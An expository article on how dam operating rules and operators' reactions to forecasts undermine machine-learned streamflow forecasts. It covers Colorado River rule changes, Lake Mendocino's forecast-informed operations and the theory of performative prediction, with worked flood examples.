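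The agency's own projections had a similar problem for a while. In June it published a two-year projection that still assumed the expiring guidelines, and so showed Lake Powell falling to the minimum level for generating power in spring 2027. According to Basin Now's *Bureau Of Reclamation Releases ‘June 24-Month Study’* (2026), the agency itself pointed out that this result came from the old rules. The forecasters knew a change was coming but had no new rule to use. Guessing one would have been difficult. In July the government was still suggesting that cuts to the three downstream states could reach 3 million acre-feet a year, as ABC News' *Federal government orders steep Colorado River water cuts* (2026) reports, but the final figure was 1.25 million.

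In August the agency put the new guidelines into its projection, which it could do because its simulation contains the release rule as a separate part. In a neural network trained on past releases, the rule is mixed up with everything else the network has learned, so nobody can replace it separately. PLSTM-Reg, the network Yu and colleagues trained on 256 reservoirs, has no input for the rules in force. If its training record covers several sets of rules, a network like this will tend to learn some average of them.

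Even a simulation with the correct release rule needs assumptions about what people downstream will do. Arizona is due to lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, and the three states are also supposed to save at least another 700,000 over the two years. Farmers and cities will decide how to use less, and their choices will affect flows in the canals and the lower river. Earlier, smaller cuts may be a poor guide to those choices, for the reasons Lucas gave.

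The new rule may not last. Wallace reports that Nevada has sued to overturn the ten-year framework, arguing that the state could eventually lose about 71% of its share of the river. On 3 December, Heath (2026) reported in *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules* on another suit, which accuses the agencies of breaking environmental law and concerns a threatened fish in the Grand Canyon. Even if the courts uphold the rules, the government expects to issue new ones every two years until 2036, unless the states agree on something longer. A network would have little data from which to learn each rule, because two years of daily records contain about 730 flows but only two annual release decisions.

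### Past and optimised operation on the Hanjiang

A model of past releases describes only one way an operator could run a dam. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Projections of future hydrological drought in a reservoir-regulated region*, compared past operation with alternatives at Ankang, a hydropower reservoir on the upper Hanjiang River in central China. They trained one LSTM to predict inflow from the weather and another to predict releases from inflow, rainfall, storage and time of year. Their records ran from 1992 to 2020. For monthly releases, NSE was 0.91 in the training years and 0.89 in the test years, 2015 to 2020.

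These scores are weaker evidence about the operator's rule than they seem. The reservoir's usable storage holds only about a month of the river's flow, so monthly releases must follow the inflow fairly closely under almost any rule. He and colleagues also note that the test years had a similar climate to the training years, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform under contrasting conditions.

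The researchers then simulated the river to the end of the century under several climate scenarios, assuming at first that the operator would run the dam as before. In the hottest scenario, running the dam this way shortened the longest seasonal drought below it from 33 months to 9. That result assumes operators will keep their 1992 to 2020 habits for another 80 years, through droughts much worse than any they have dealt with. If droughts push officials to change rules, that assumption is least likely to hold in the hottest scenario, where it matters most.

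He and colleagues also used an optimisation algorithm to find 100 alternative policies, each with a different balance between total electricity output and how dependably the dam can supply a guaranteed amount. In most scenarios, the policies produced similar amounts of electricity per year but differed widely in dependability, and there were clear trade-offs between hydropower benefits and drought risk downstream. An operator could therefore change the river's droughts by switching policies while keeping annual power output about the same. A forecaster couldn't tell from climate data alone which policy the operator had chosen.

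All of these policies are simulated, so the study doesn't measure how badly a trained model fails after a real change. Researchers could measure that by training a model on the years before a known rule change and scoring it on the years after. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, didn't separate the dams whose rules had changed from the others.

The adoption of the 2007 guidelines on the Colorado would make a reasonable test. Researchers could train a model on flows up to 2007, score it on flows from 2008 onwards, and compare how much its errors grew below Glen Canyon Dam with how much they grew on the undammed rivers upstream.

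## What happens when the decision makers act on the forecast?

An operator who follows the same rule for years can still make a forecast wrong if the rule depends partly on that forecast. A forecast is self-defeating if the actions it prompts make it wrong, and self-fulfilling if they make it right.

Suppose a storm is approaching a town below a dam. The town starts to flood when the river reaches 500 cubic metres per second, and the river will peak at 600 if the dam's operator does nothing. The operator can lower the peak by emptying part of the reservoir before the storm arrives, but will do so only if the forecast peak is high enough.

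Consider two possible operators. The first acts only on a forecast above 500, and then always cuts the peak to 450. The second responds gradually. For any forecast above 400,

peak = 600 − 0.5 × (forecast − 400)

| Published forecast | Peak with the threshold operator | Peak with the gradual operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 450 | 600 | 575 |
| 500 | 600 | 550 |
| 533 | 450 | 533 |
| 600 | 450 | 500 |
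| 620 | 450 | 490 |

With the threshold operator, no single-number forecast comes true, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the operator will respond. Any forecast up to 500 leads to a peak of 600, and any higher forecast leads to a peak of 450. If the forecaster published 450, the peak that follows a warning, the operator would not act and the town would flood.

With the gradual operator, a forecast of about 533 comes true. Setting the peak equal to the forecast in the formula gives 1.5 × forecast = 800, and dividing 800 by 1.5 gives about 533. The operator responds to this forecast, but not by enough, and the town floods as predicted. A forecast of 620 would have prevented the flood, although it would have been 130 higher than the actual peak.

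A self-fulfilling forecast, by contrast, helps cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a river will carry 50 units of water next week if farmers behave as usual. If they hear a forecast below 40, they expect a ban on pumping, so they hurry to fill their ponds and take another 20 units, leaving 30. A forecast of 50 would therefore come true, and so would a forecast of 30. Either forecast would look accurate, but the flow would fall to 30 only because the forecast led farmers to pump more.

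### The 1954 proofs

Economists were discussing this problem long before AI river forecasts existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani argued the opposite in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls the same year.

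Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sums up their reasoning. Let P be the public forecast and p the outcome. Since people respond to the forecast, the outcome depends on it:

p = R(P)

A forecast P comes true if R(P) = P, which makes P a fixed point of R. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

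With a single number to forecast, the proof takes only a few steps:

1. Choose a range that contains every possible outcome, and consider only forecasts within that range.
2. At the bottom of the range, the outcome can't be below the forecast, so R(P) − P is zero or positive.
3. At the top, the outcome can't be above the forecast, so R(P) − P is zero or negative.
4. If R is continuous, R(P) − P can't get from positive to negative without passing through zero, and the forecast comes true where it is zero.

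For the gradual operator, R(P) − P is 200 at a forecast of 400 and −100 at a forecast of 600, and it passes through zero at 533. For the threshold operator, the difference is 100 at a forecast of 500 and about −50 just above 500, so it jumps over zero. Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but it isn't always necessary, since the farmers' response also jumps and two forecasts still come true.

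Real operators often have thresholds, where a warning either triggers a release or doesn't, so the proofs don't cover every dam, even in principle. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct forecast exists in principle.

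### Finding the forecast that comes true

Even if a correct forecast exists, the proofs don't show how to find it. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the gradual operator trusts the forecaster only half as much as the formula assumes, so that the 0.5 in the formula should be 0.25. The forecast that comes true is then 560. A forecaster who doesn't know about the operator's doubts will publish 533, and the river will peak at 567.

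Palacio-Vera argues that this requirement is less strict when a forecast concerns a large crowd whose members learn from their mistakes. In a traffic jam, for example, drivers want to do the opposite of what they expect other drivers to do. If enough people behave this way, his model allows a correct public forecast even when the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it, as long as the forecaster could have made a correct private one. In a bank run, people copy what they expect others to do, and the forecaster's credibility matters much more. The argument applies better to thousands of irrigators than to a dam, where one operator's response can decide the outcome.

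A forecaster might also learn the response from experience. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can find forecasts that are correct on average without knowing R in advance, by publishing forecasts, observing what happens and adjusting. This works even if R has jumps, though the algorithm may then have to choose the published number partly at random.

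Suppose the same storm approaches the threshold operator many times. The forecaster publishes 500 in a third of the storms, chosen at random, and a number just above 500 in the rest. The river peaks at 600 when the forecast is 500 and at 450 when it is higher, so both the forecasts and the peaks average about 500. Yet every forecast is wrong by about 50 or 100, and the town floods in one storm out of three. If the forecaster always published the higher number, each forecast would be about 50 too high, but the errors would be smaller on average and the town would never flood.

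Perdomo gives a more extreme case, about an event that either happens or doesn't. If the forecast probability is 50% or less, the true probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast, and if the forecast is above 50%, it is one point lower. Forecasts mixed at random around 50% are correct on average, but they make the event about as likely as not, and their mean squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here. A forecast of 0% would make the event almost certain not to happen, and a forecast of 100% would make it almost certain to happen. The error in either case would be only 0.01. If the event were a flood, those two forecasts would be equally accurate, but the town's residents would prefer the forecast of 0%.

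The learning method also needs many forecasts during which the way people respond stays the same. The bound on its error falls roughly with the inverse square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes about four times as many. A website that makes thousands of predictions a day can reach that number quickly, but a flood forecaster may see only one or two dangerous storms in a winter, and the operator's trust may change after each one.

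### Lake Mendocino

At Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, a forecast has become part of the operating rule. The lake lies behind Coyote Valley Dam, completed in 1959, and helps supply water to about 650,000 people. Much of the region's rain comes from a few winter atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air from the Pacific. The US Army Corps of Engineers controls releases when the water rises into the space reserved for floods, and the local water agency, Sonoma Water, controls them when the lake is lower.

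Under the old manual, the Corps had to release water after a storm to make room for the next one, even if the forecast was dry. One of its managers describes this practice in Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The Corps revised the manual in 1986 and 2011 but did not change the flood schedule. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) quotes a sentence added to the Corps's general regulations in 2016, under which operators may use forecasts for planning but should base releases on observed conditions as far as practicable.

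The alternative is forecast-informed reservoir operations, or FIRO. Operators keep some of the water from a storm if the forecast is dry, and release it if another large storm is forecast. Researchers first tested the idea in simulations of Lake Mendocino. The Corps then approved temporary departures from the manual, beginning with the 2019 water year (October 2018 through September 2019). That year was fairly wet, and the next was the third driest in a 127-year record. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography, FIRO increased stored water by 19%, or more than 11,000 acre-feet, in 2020.

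The Corps approved a permanent manual on 8 October 2025, the first of its manuals to include FIRO. The legal boundary between the water supply space and the flood space hasn't moved. In winter it is at 68,400 acre-feet, but operators may now hold up to 11,650 acre-feet above it, for a total of 80,050. The limits rise in spring as the flood season ends. According to the Corps' draft assessment of the change, summarised in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, operators would rely on five-day streamflow forecasts from the National Weather Service. The operators keep full discretion, so even someone with the same forecast can't be certain what they will do.

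The five days come from the time it takes to move the water. Talbot and Yeates explain that operators need two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville, a downstream town that often floods. If operators started later, the released water could still be in the river when the storm arrived and make the flood worse. In the 2025 water year, operators used forecasts to empty flood space five times.

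On 16 April 2026 the lake's measured storage was 84,036 acre-feet, according to Sonoma Water's *Russian River Hydrologic & Water Quality Report* (2026). Donald Seymour, an engineer at the agency, said it would have held less than 68,000 without FIRO, according to the Water Education Foundation's summary of a local news story. His figure is an estimate of what would have happened under the old practice, and he co-chairs the committee that runs the programme. The difference of more than 16,000 acre-feet is also larger than the extra winter space. That could be because operators caught more water as the limits rose in spring, but the news summary doesn't explain the calculation.

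Other figures support the claim that the lake now holds more water after winter. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from the Scripps centre that helped develop the method, puts the total gain at Lake Mendocino from 2017 to March 2026 at about 54,500 acre-feet. It also says FIRO helped keep the lake from going dry in 2021 and 2022. The effect on flood safety is harder to judge because a few winters are a weak test of how the rule handles the rarest storms.

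### A model trained on the old record

A neural network trained on flows from before 2019 would have learned the old practice. Suppose a January storm leaves 75,000 acre-feet in the lake. The table shows what operators would typically do next, assuming they use their discretion as intended under the new manual.

| Five-day forecast | Old practice | With FIRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | Release 6,600 acre-feet | Hold the water |
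| Large storm | Release 6,600 acre-feet | Release 6,600 acre-feet before the storm |

The network would predict a release in both cases, but that prediction would now be wrong if the forecast is dry. The error could be much larger if the lake were at the new winter limit. Releasing all 11,650 acre-feet over two days would add an average of about 83 cubic metres per second to the river. The network would predict this water soon after the first storm, but it might not come until just before the next storm, perhaps weeks later.

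This case involves both a rule change and a hidden decision. The network's inputs are identical in the two rows of the table because they don't include the forecast. Adding the five-day forecast as an input would help only if the training record included years in which operators acted on it. In the earlier record, releases followed the same schedule whether the forecast was wet or dry, so a network trained on it would learn to ignore the forecast. Operators have acted on forecasts since the trials began, but those years are few and the operators were still testing the method.

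Accuracy scores from before the trials are therefore a poor guide to how such a network would do now. The network that Ouyang and colleagues tested did well near Hopland, downstream of Coyote Valley Dam, but all its training and test years fell under the old flood schedule.

Releasing water from the lake doesn't change how much rain falls above it or how much water flows in, so the operators' decisions don't make a forecast of the inflow less accurate. But the operators use forecasts to decide how much water to send to Guerneville, so a forecast of the flow there can defeat itself. Forecasting that flow therefore requires a model of the operators, which an inflow forecast doesn't need, though both may use the same weather data.

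The lake's level also depends on decisions and weather after the winter. By November 2026 it was more than 7 feet lower than a year earlier, and the Corps had closed both boat ramps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops* (2026). To forecast the November level, a model would have had to predict both the extra water in April and where it went in summer.

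More rivers are likely to change in this way. Talbot and Yeates list 20 dams in California, Oregon and Washington as FIRO sites, though most don't yet have a permanent new manual. A 2024 law requires the Corps to include FIRO in its manual updates as far as practicable. The method won't suit every dam, because rain forecasts are better in the West than in the central and southeastern states. Operators at many US dams seem to have used forecasts informally for years. Some also respond to seasonal forecasts. CBS News' *Placer County Water Agency preparing reservoirs for El Niño, wetter weather* (November 2026) reported that a Californian agency was making room in its reservoirs because the winter might be wetter than usual.

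### Emptying small reservoirs before a flood

Forecast errors do more harm when operators act on them. In *Forecast-based operation of repurposed small reservoirs*, Ho, Lang and Ehret (2026) simulated forecast-based operation of 30 flood reservoirs in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, each with a capacity of less than 5 million cubic metres. Operators keep space free in these reservoirs for floods. The researchers asked whether operators could also store water for dry periods if they emptied the reservoirs whenever a flood was forecast.

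For the years 2010 to 2021, the researchers used archived weather forecasts to recreate the 24-hour streamflow forecast that operators would have had each hour. In the simulation, the operator follows these steps every hour:

1. If the inflow is already above the flood limit, store the excess.
2. If the forecast goes above the flood limit, release as much water as the river can carry without flooding.
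3. If the forecast goes above a lower warning threshold, release water at a set rate.
4. Otherwise, store water when the inflow is high enough, and release it when the river or nearby crops need it.

Ho and colleagues tested ten values each for the warning threshold, the release rate in step 3 and the inflow at which storage begins, which gave 1,000 combinations per reservoir. They rejected any combination that increased flooding. Some reservoirs had no acceptable combination, while others had more than 900.

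They compared the best remaining rule with an operator who knows exactly when each flood will start. When the stored water was used to top up the river in dry periods, the benefit at the median reservoir was 13 percentage points lower with real forecasts. When it was used for irrigation, the median loss was zero and the mean loss was 8.5 points. At a few reservoirs, real forecasts did better than perfect knowledge of the timing, but only because the researchers required the operator with that knowledge to empty the reservoir completely before every flood.

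If the forecast misses a flood, the reservoir may still be full when the water arrives, whereas a false alarm leads the operator to release water that farms or the river may need later. Even one false alarm can do serious harm if it comes just before a dry spell. Some reservoirs lost 20 to 40 points of benefit even though fewer than 2% of their forecasts involved a predicted or actual flood.

The usual measures of forecast accuracy did little to explain the losses. One of them, the critical success index, is

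CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

where a hit is a flood that the forecast correctly predicted. In a three-day sample at the Federbach reservoir, there were 9 hits, 7 misses and 3 false alarms, which gives a CSI of 9/19, or 0.47. At the Rehnenmühle reservoir, CSI over the whole period was 0.95, close to perfect. Yet this was one of the four reservoirs where the benefit changed by 50 points or more in at least one use. Its inflow is above the flood limit so often that about two-thirds of all forecasts predicted a flood, and the simulated operator kept emptying the reservoir.

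The best rules stored water early and kept it as long as was safe. More cautious rules were less likely to increase flooding but usually provided less water. These results probably overstate somewhat how well the best rules work, because the researchers appear to have chosen and scored them on the same years. Several reservoirs also had no floods in those years, so the simulation couldn't show whether a rule was safe for them. The simulated operators always obeyed the rule, whereas a real operator who had just wasted a lot of water on a false alarm might hesitate the next time.

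### When a useful warning counts as a false alarm

The same measures can be misleading when operators succeed. If a forecaster warns of a flood and the operator prevents it, the town's gauge never reaches flood level, so anyone who compares the warning with the gauge will count a false alarm.

In this invented example, ten storms would each flood a town if nobody acted. With at least three days' notice, the dam operator can prevent eight of the floods. The last row is for a different river with no dam, where only two of the ten storms are dangerous.

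| Forecaster | Hits | False alarms | Misses | CSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns five days before every storm | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Warns one hour before every storm | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns five days before every storm, no dam | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The forecaster who warns an hour ahead gets a perfect score because the operator has no time to prevent the floods. The forecaster who warns five days ahead gives the operator time to prevent eight floods, and scores 0.2. The forecaster on the undammed river also scores 0.2, because eight of the warnings were wrong. Someone who sees only the warnings and the gauge readings can't tell a prevented flood from a bad forecast. Palacio-Vera describes the general problem, which is that a self-defeating forecast can make a correct theory look false and a self-fulfilling one can make a false theory look correct.

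The problem can even affect forecasts that no operator has read. Researchers often test a new model on storms from past decades, and operators may have responded to other forecasts of those storms at the time. Some of the false alarms in tests of Google's global flood model, for example, could be floods that somebody prevented, but the published scores don't show how many.

Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring their forecasts against the flow into each reservoir, which the operator's releases don't affect. This works if there is a gauge above the dam and no other operator farther upstream. It is less useful for judging warnings to a town, where the flow also depends on tributaries and on the dam. A forecaster would then need a record of the release and a good model of the river to estimate what the peak would have been without the release.

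Without such evidence, a forecaster could explain away every false alarm as a flood that the operator had prevented. Release records can rule out some of these claims. If the operator released nothing before the storm and held nothing back during it, the warning was wrong. Outsiders can't check this when operators keep their release records private.

Prevented floods can also mislead a model that learns from the town's gauge. After years of successful releases, its training record will contain many heavy storms followed by moderate flows, so it will learn that heavy storms don't flood the town. That is true only while somebody keeps warning the operator. If the operator began to rely on this model instead, the warnings would stop and the next heavy storm could flood the town.

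## Does retraining on the new data solve the problem?

Forecasters usually retrain a model on newer data when its forecasts start to go wrong. If an operator has adopted a new rule and sticks to it, retraining works once the record contains enough examples of the new behaviour. But if the operator acts on the forecasts, the retrained model's forecasts will change the operator's behaviour again, so the newest data may be out of date as soon as the forecaster starts using the retrained model.

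Juan Perdomo and three colleagues set out a mathematical theory of this cycle in 2020 and called it performative prediction. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the name to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs an action instead of describing one. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that the effect often appears in machine learning as distribution shift. A forecaster who sees only that the data have changed may not realise that the model helped change them.

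### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, deploying the model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). The performative risk is the model's average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

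The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the outcomes that follow.

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A forecaster can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. Checking that it is optimal is much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. The forecaster has to compare it with every other model on the data that the other model would have produced, and nobody has observed most of those data.

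### When retraining settles down

The gradual operator from the flood example lowers a peak of 600 cubic metres per second by 0.5 for each unit the forecast is above 400. Suppose every winter brings storms of this kind, and the model is a single number, the forecast peak. After each winter, the forecaster retrains the model by setting it to the average peak of that winter's storms, then publishes that number as the next forecast. The table also shows an operator with a response strength of 1.2 instead of 0.5. Neither operator responds to a forecast of 400 or less.

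| Winter | Forecast (strength 0.5) | Peak | Forecast (strength 1.2) | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 | 500 | 600 | 360 |
| 2 | 500 | 550 | 360 | 600 |
| 3 | 550 | 525 | 600 | 360 |
| 4 | 525 | 537.5 | 360 | 600 |

At a strength of 0.5, each retraining halves the distance to 533, the forecast that comes true. At a strength of 1.2, the forecast swings between 600 and 360 forever and is wrong by 240 every time. The town floods every second winter, when the forecast is lowest. A forecast of about 491 would come true with this operator, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. A forecast that starts at 500 goes to 480, 504 and then 475, and the swings keep growing until they reach the cycle between 600 and 360.

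The 2020 theory includes a theorem that says when retraining is guaranteed to settle down. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate its conditions, which involve three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The theory measures the gap between distributions with the "earth mover's" distance, the least average distance that one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.
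- The smoothness β limits how strongly the loss responds to the data. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.
- The strong convexity γ sets a minimum curvature for the loss. Plotted against the parameters, the loss must be shaped like a bowl that curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so it has a single lowest point.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, which the formula calls θₛ:

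distance of new model from θₛ ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance of old model from θₛ

The reasoning has three steps:

1. If the current model is one unit away from the stable one, its data differ from the stable model's data by at most ε.
2. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ.
3. In a bowl with curvature γ, such a change moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. The lowest point is the retrained model.

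For squared error on a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ equals ε, which is the response strength in the flood example. The theorem guarantees that retraining converges when the response strength is 0.5, but not when it is 1.2, and here retraining fails at 1.2.

An LSTM doesn't meet the conditions because its loss has many local minima, so it isn't convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. That suits rivers better, since a dam operator sees only the forecast. This version doesn't require that convexity, but it does require stronger assumptions about how people respond.

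### Why the most accurate forecast may be the wrong one to publish

In the flood example so far, the stable forecast is also the most accurate one. Now suppose that the larger the forecast, the harder it is to predict exactly how much water the operator will release. Peaks then scatter around their average with a variance of 30 times the forecast. The best fit to any given set of peaks is still their average, so 533 remains the stable forecast at a strength of 0.5. The expected squared error, however, is now

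(forecast − average peak)² + 30 × forecast

| Forecast | Average peak | Squared gap | Variance | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 533.3 | 533.3 | 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 526.7 | 536.7 | 100 | 15,800 | 15,900 |
| 520.0 | 540.0 | 400 | 15,600 | 16,000 |

The error is lowest when the forecast is about 527, so an algorithm that minimises performative risk would publish a forecast 10 units below the expected peak. The lower forecast leads the operator to release less water in advance, which makes the peak easier to predict. This reduces squared error by 0.6% but makes the average flood 3 units higher.

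Few towns would want that trade. People deciding whether to leave their homes expect the forecast to be an honest estimate, and this one is deliberately low. The problem is that performative risk counts forecast errors but not flood damage. The distortion is small here, and Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) prove in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* that stable and optimal models are close together if people respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. But a small gap between two forecasts can matter if a flood threshold lies between them.

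A forecaster could also shade the forecast to help the town, for example by publishing 620 instead of 533, which would prevent the flood. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe two views of such influence, which they take from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, a forecast's influence can be good, which might justify publishing 620. On the "mitigation" view, the forecaster should correct for people's response to the forecast, which means publishing 533 and letting the town flood as predicted. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the appraisal view can undermine a model's credibility and the mitigation view can give up benefits. At the dam, an operator who found out about the shading might start to discount every forecast, and then 620 would no longer be high enough to prevent the flood.

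### Slow responses and outside changes

The basic theory assumes that people have fully responded to each model before the forecaster retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a full response may take hours for drivers using a navigation app but years for loan applicants. To account for this delay, Brown and colleagues let the outcome depend on past behaviour as well as the current model.

A slow response can help, because the operators who haven't yet responded to the new forecast dampen the swings. Suppose the forecaster serves many dams, all with a response strength of 1.2. Each winter a random half of the operators look at the new forecast, and the others do what they did the winter before. The first forecast is again 600. Half of the dams cut the peak to 360 and the other half leave it at 600, so the average is 480. Publishing 480 leads to an average of 492, and publishing 492 leads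 to 491, which is almost exactly the forecast that comes true.

With fast operators, a cautious forecaster can get the same numbers by moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest peak each time. The forecaster can also update a model privately as often as necessary, because only deploying a new version changes the data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, bases its analysis on this distinction between updating and deploying.

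Brown and colleagues also study a forecaster who waits for the response to each model to settle before retraining. This can reduce computation, and it converges if the response is weak enough. At these dams, though, it would bring the swings back, because the forecaster would wait until every operator had cut the peak to 360 and then publish 360.

Memory does harm if past outcomes push in the same direction as the forecast. In an example by Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is

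1 + ε × last outcome + ε × forecast

The middle term, which adds memory, lowers the limit on ε: retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5, rather than below 1. At an ε of 0.6, the forecasts grow without limit, whereas they would settle at 2.5 if there were no memory.

Outcomes also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the forecast. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from outside influences and the rest responds to the model. The condition for convergence then relaxes to

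(1 − α) × εβ/γ < 1

Suppose the operator with a strength of 1.2 can't act in a quarter of storms because the gates are under repair. The effective strength is then 0.9, and retraining on the average peak gives forecasts of 600, 420, 582 and 436, which slowly approach 505.

The outside part may also drift, for example because the climate is changing, and the stable forecast then moves with it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining is at most a constant times the sum of two distances: how far the first model was from its target, and how far the target has moved since. Retraining therefore works when the drift is slow, but not when the target makes large, unpredictable jumps. Lee and Zrnic also assume that people always respond to a given model in the same way, so their result does not cover changes like the new manual at Lake Mendocino, which changed how operators respond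 to a forecast.

### Retraining on the whole record

In the earlier examples, the forecaster retrains on only the latest winter's data. Farina and Perdomo study what happens if the forecaster retrains on all the data collected so far. The table repeats the example of the gradual operator at a strength of 1.2 and adds the threshold operator, who cuts the peak from 600 to 450 whenever the forecast is above 500. Both operators' records start with one earlier winter, when there was no forecast and the river peaked at 600.

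| Winter | Forecast (gradual) | Peak | Forecast (threshold) | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 | 360 | 600 | 450 |
| 2 | 480 | 504 | 525 | 450 |
| 3 | 488 | 494 | 500 | 600 |
| 4 | 490 | 492 | 525 | 450 |
| 5 | 490 | 492 | 510 | 450 |
| 6 | 490 | 491 | 500 | 600 |

With the gradual operator, the forecast now approaches 491, because each new winter has less weight as the record grows. With the threshold operator, no single forecast is stable, and the forecasts hover around 500.

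Farina and Perdomo prove that a weaker kind of stability is possible even in that case. They let the forecaster pick a model at random from all those trained so far each time a forecast is due. The mixture counts as stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. Their theorem bounds the shortfall:

shortfall from stability ≤ regret / number of rounds

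Regret is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Some learning algorithms keep regret low even against an opponent who chooses each data point after seeing the model. People who respond to a forecast can't raise regret more than such an opponent could, so this guarantee holds however they respond. For retraining with a strongly convex loss, regret per round shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/T, where T is the number of rounds.

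Stability of this kind doesn't guarantee good forecasts. With the threshold operator, the town still floods every third winter, while always publishing a number just above 500 would prevent every flood and halve the average squared error. No fixed forecast does better than the mixture on the data collected while the mixture was in use, but publishing a different forecast would have changed the operator's decisions and therefore the data.

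Retraining on the whole record can also correct the forecast very slowly. Hydrologists usually train on decades of data (AIFL's main record ran from 1980 to 2019). If the record starts with 40 winters at 600 and the operator has a strength of 0.5, the forecast is still about 581 after ten more winters, while the river peaks at about 510. A forecaster who used only the latest winter would be within 5 units of the right answer after four retrainings.

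Choosing at random between models would be awkward for a flood service, which would have to explain why it used different models on different days. It could instead look for a single stable model, but this can be very hard when people respond strongly. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding one becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, and such problems probably have no efficient algorithm. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters. When the forecast is a single number and the response is continuous, a forecaster can find the stable value by trying a number, then going higher if the peak was above it and lower if it was below.

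*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that even an approximately stable mixture can fail to exist if the loss isn't convex. The guarantees therefore don't automatically carry over to LSTMs.

### Learning the response by experiment

To find the optimal forecast, or predict what a different forecast would do, the forecaster has to know how people respond. Past data may not show this. If the forecaster always publishes 533 before this kind of storm and the river always peaks at 533, the record fits an operator with a strength of 0.5 just as well as it fits one who ignores forecasts on a river that would have peaked at 533 anyway. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the same problem more generally as a lack of coverage in data from a single model.

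The survey describes a method with three steps:

1. Deploy a range of different models and record what happens.
2. Fit a model of the response to those records.
3. Choose the forecast with the lowest performative risk according to the fitted response.

Forecasts of 500 and 560 would be enough to learn how the gradual operator responds. They lead to peaks of 550 and 520, and a straight line through the two points gives the correct response strength of 0.5. With the threshold operator, forecasts of 520 and 560 both lead to a peak of 450, so the fitted line is flat. The forecaster would conclude that the operator ignores forecasts and publish 450, and the river would then peak at 600 and flood the town. More storms wouldn't correct this mistake unless at least one had a forecast of 500 or less. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this error, which comes from assuming the wrong form of response,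 from the error due to having too little data.

Lee and Zrnic analyse algorithms that make small random changes to each deployed model and learn from the results. If the performative risk is convex, their bound on the average extra loss shrinks in proportion to d/√T, where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of deployments. The bound becomes small only when T is much larger than d², which means well over 100 deployments for a model with ten parameters and well over ten billion for a network with 100,000 weights.

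The experiment also raises a moral problem for a flood service, which must publish forecasts it believes are wrong. A safer source of variation might be the ordinary differences between successive versions of a model, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

### Changing the world and learning from it

A forecaster may test a new model at a few dams before releasing it nationwide. If the operators at the test dams respond to the forecasts, their rivers no longer behave like the others. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much we can still learn about the whole population from a model trained on such a sample.

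Rodemann and colleagues prove upper bounds on the extra error. One part of the bound comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on m/n, the share of the sample that changed in response to the predictions. If that share stays the same, a larger sample doesn't reduce this part. They describe this as a trade-off in which the more a model changes the data, the less anyone can reliably learn from them.

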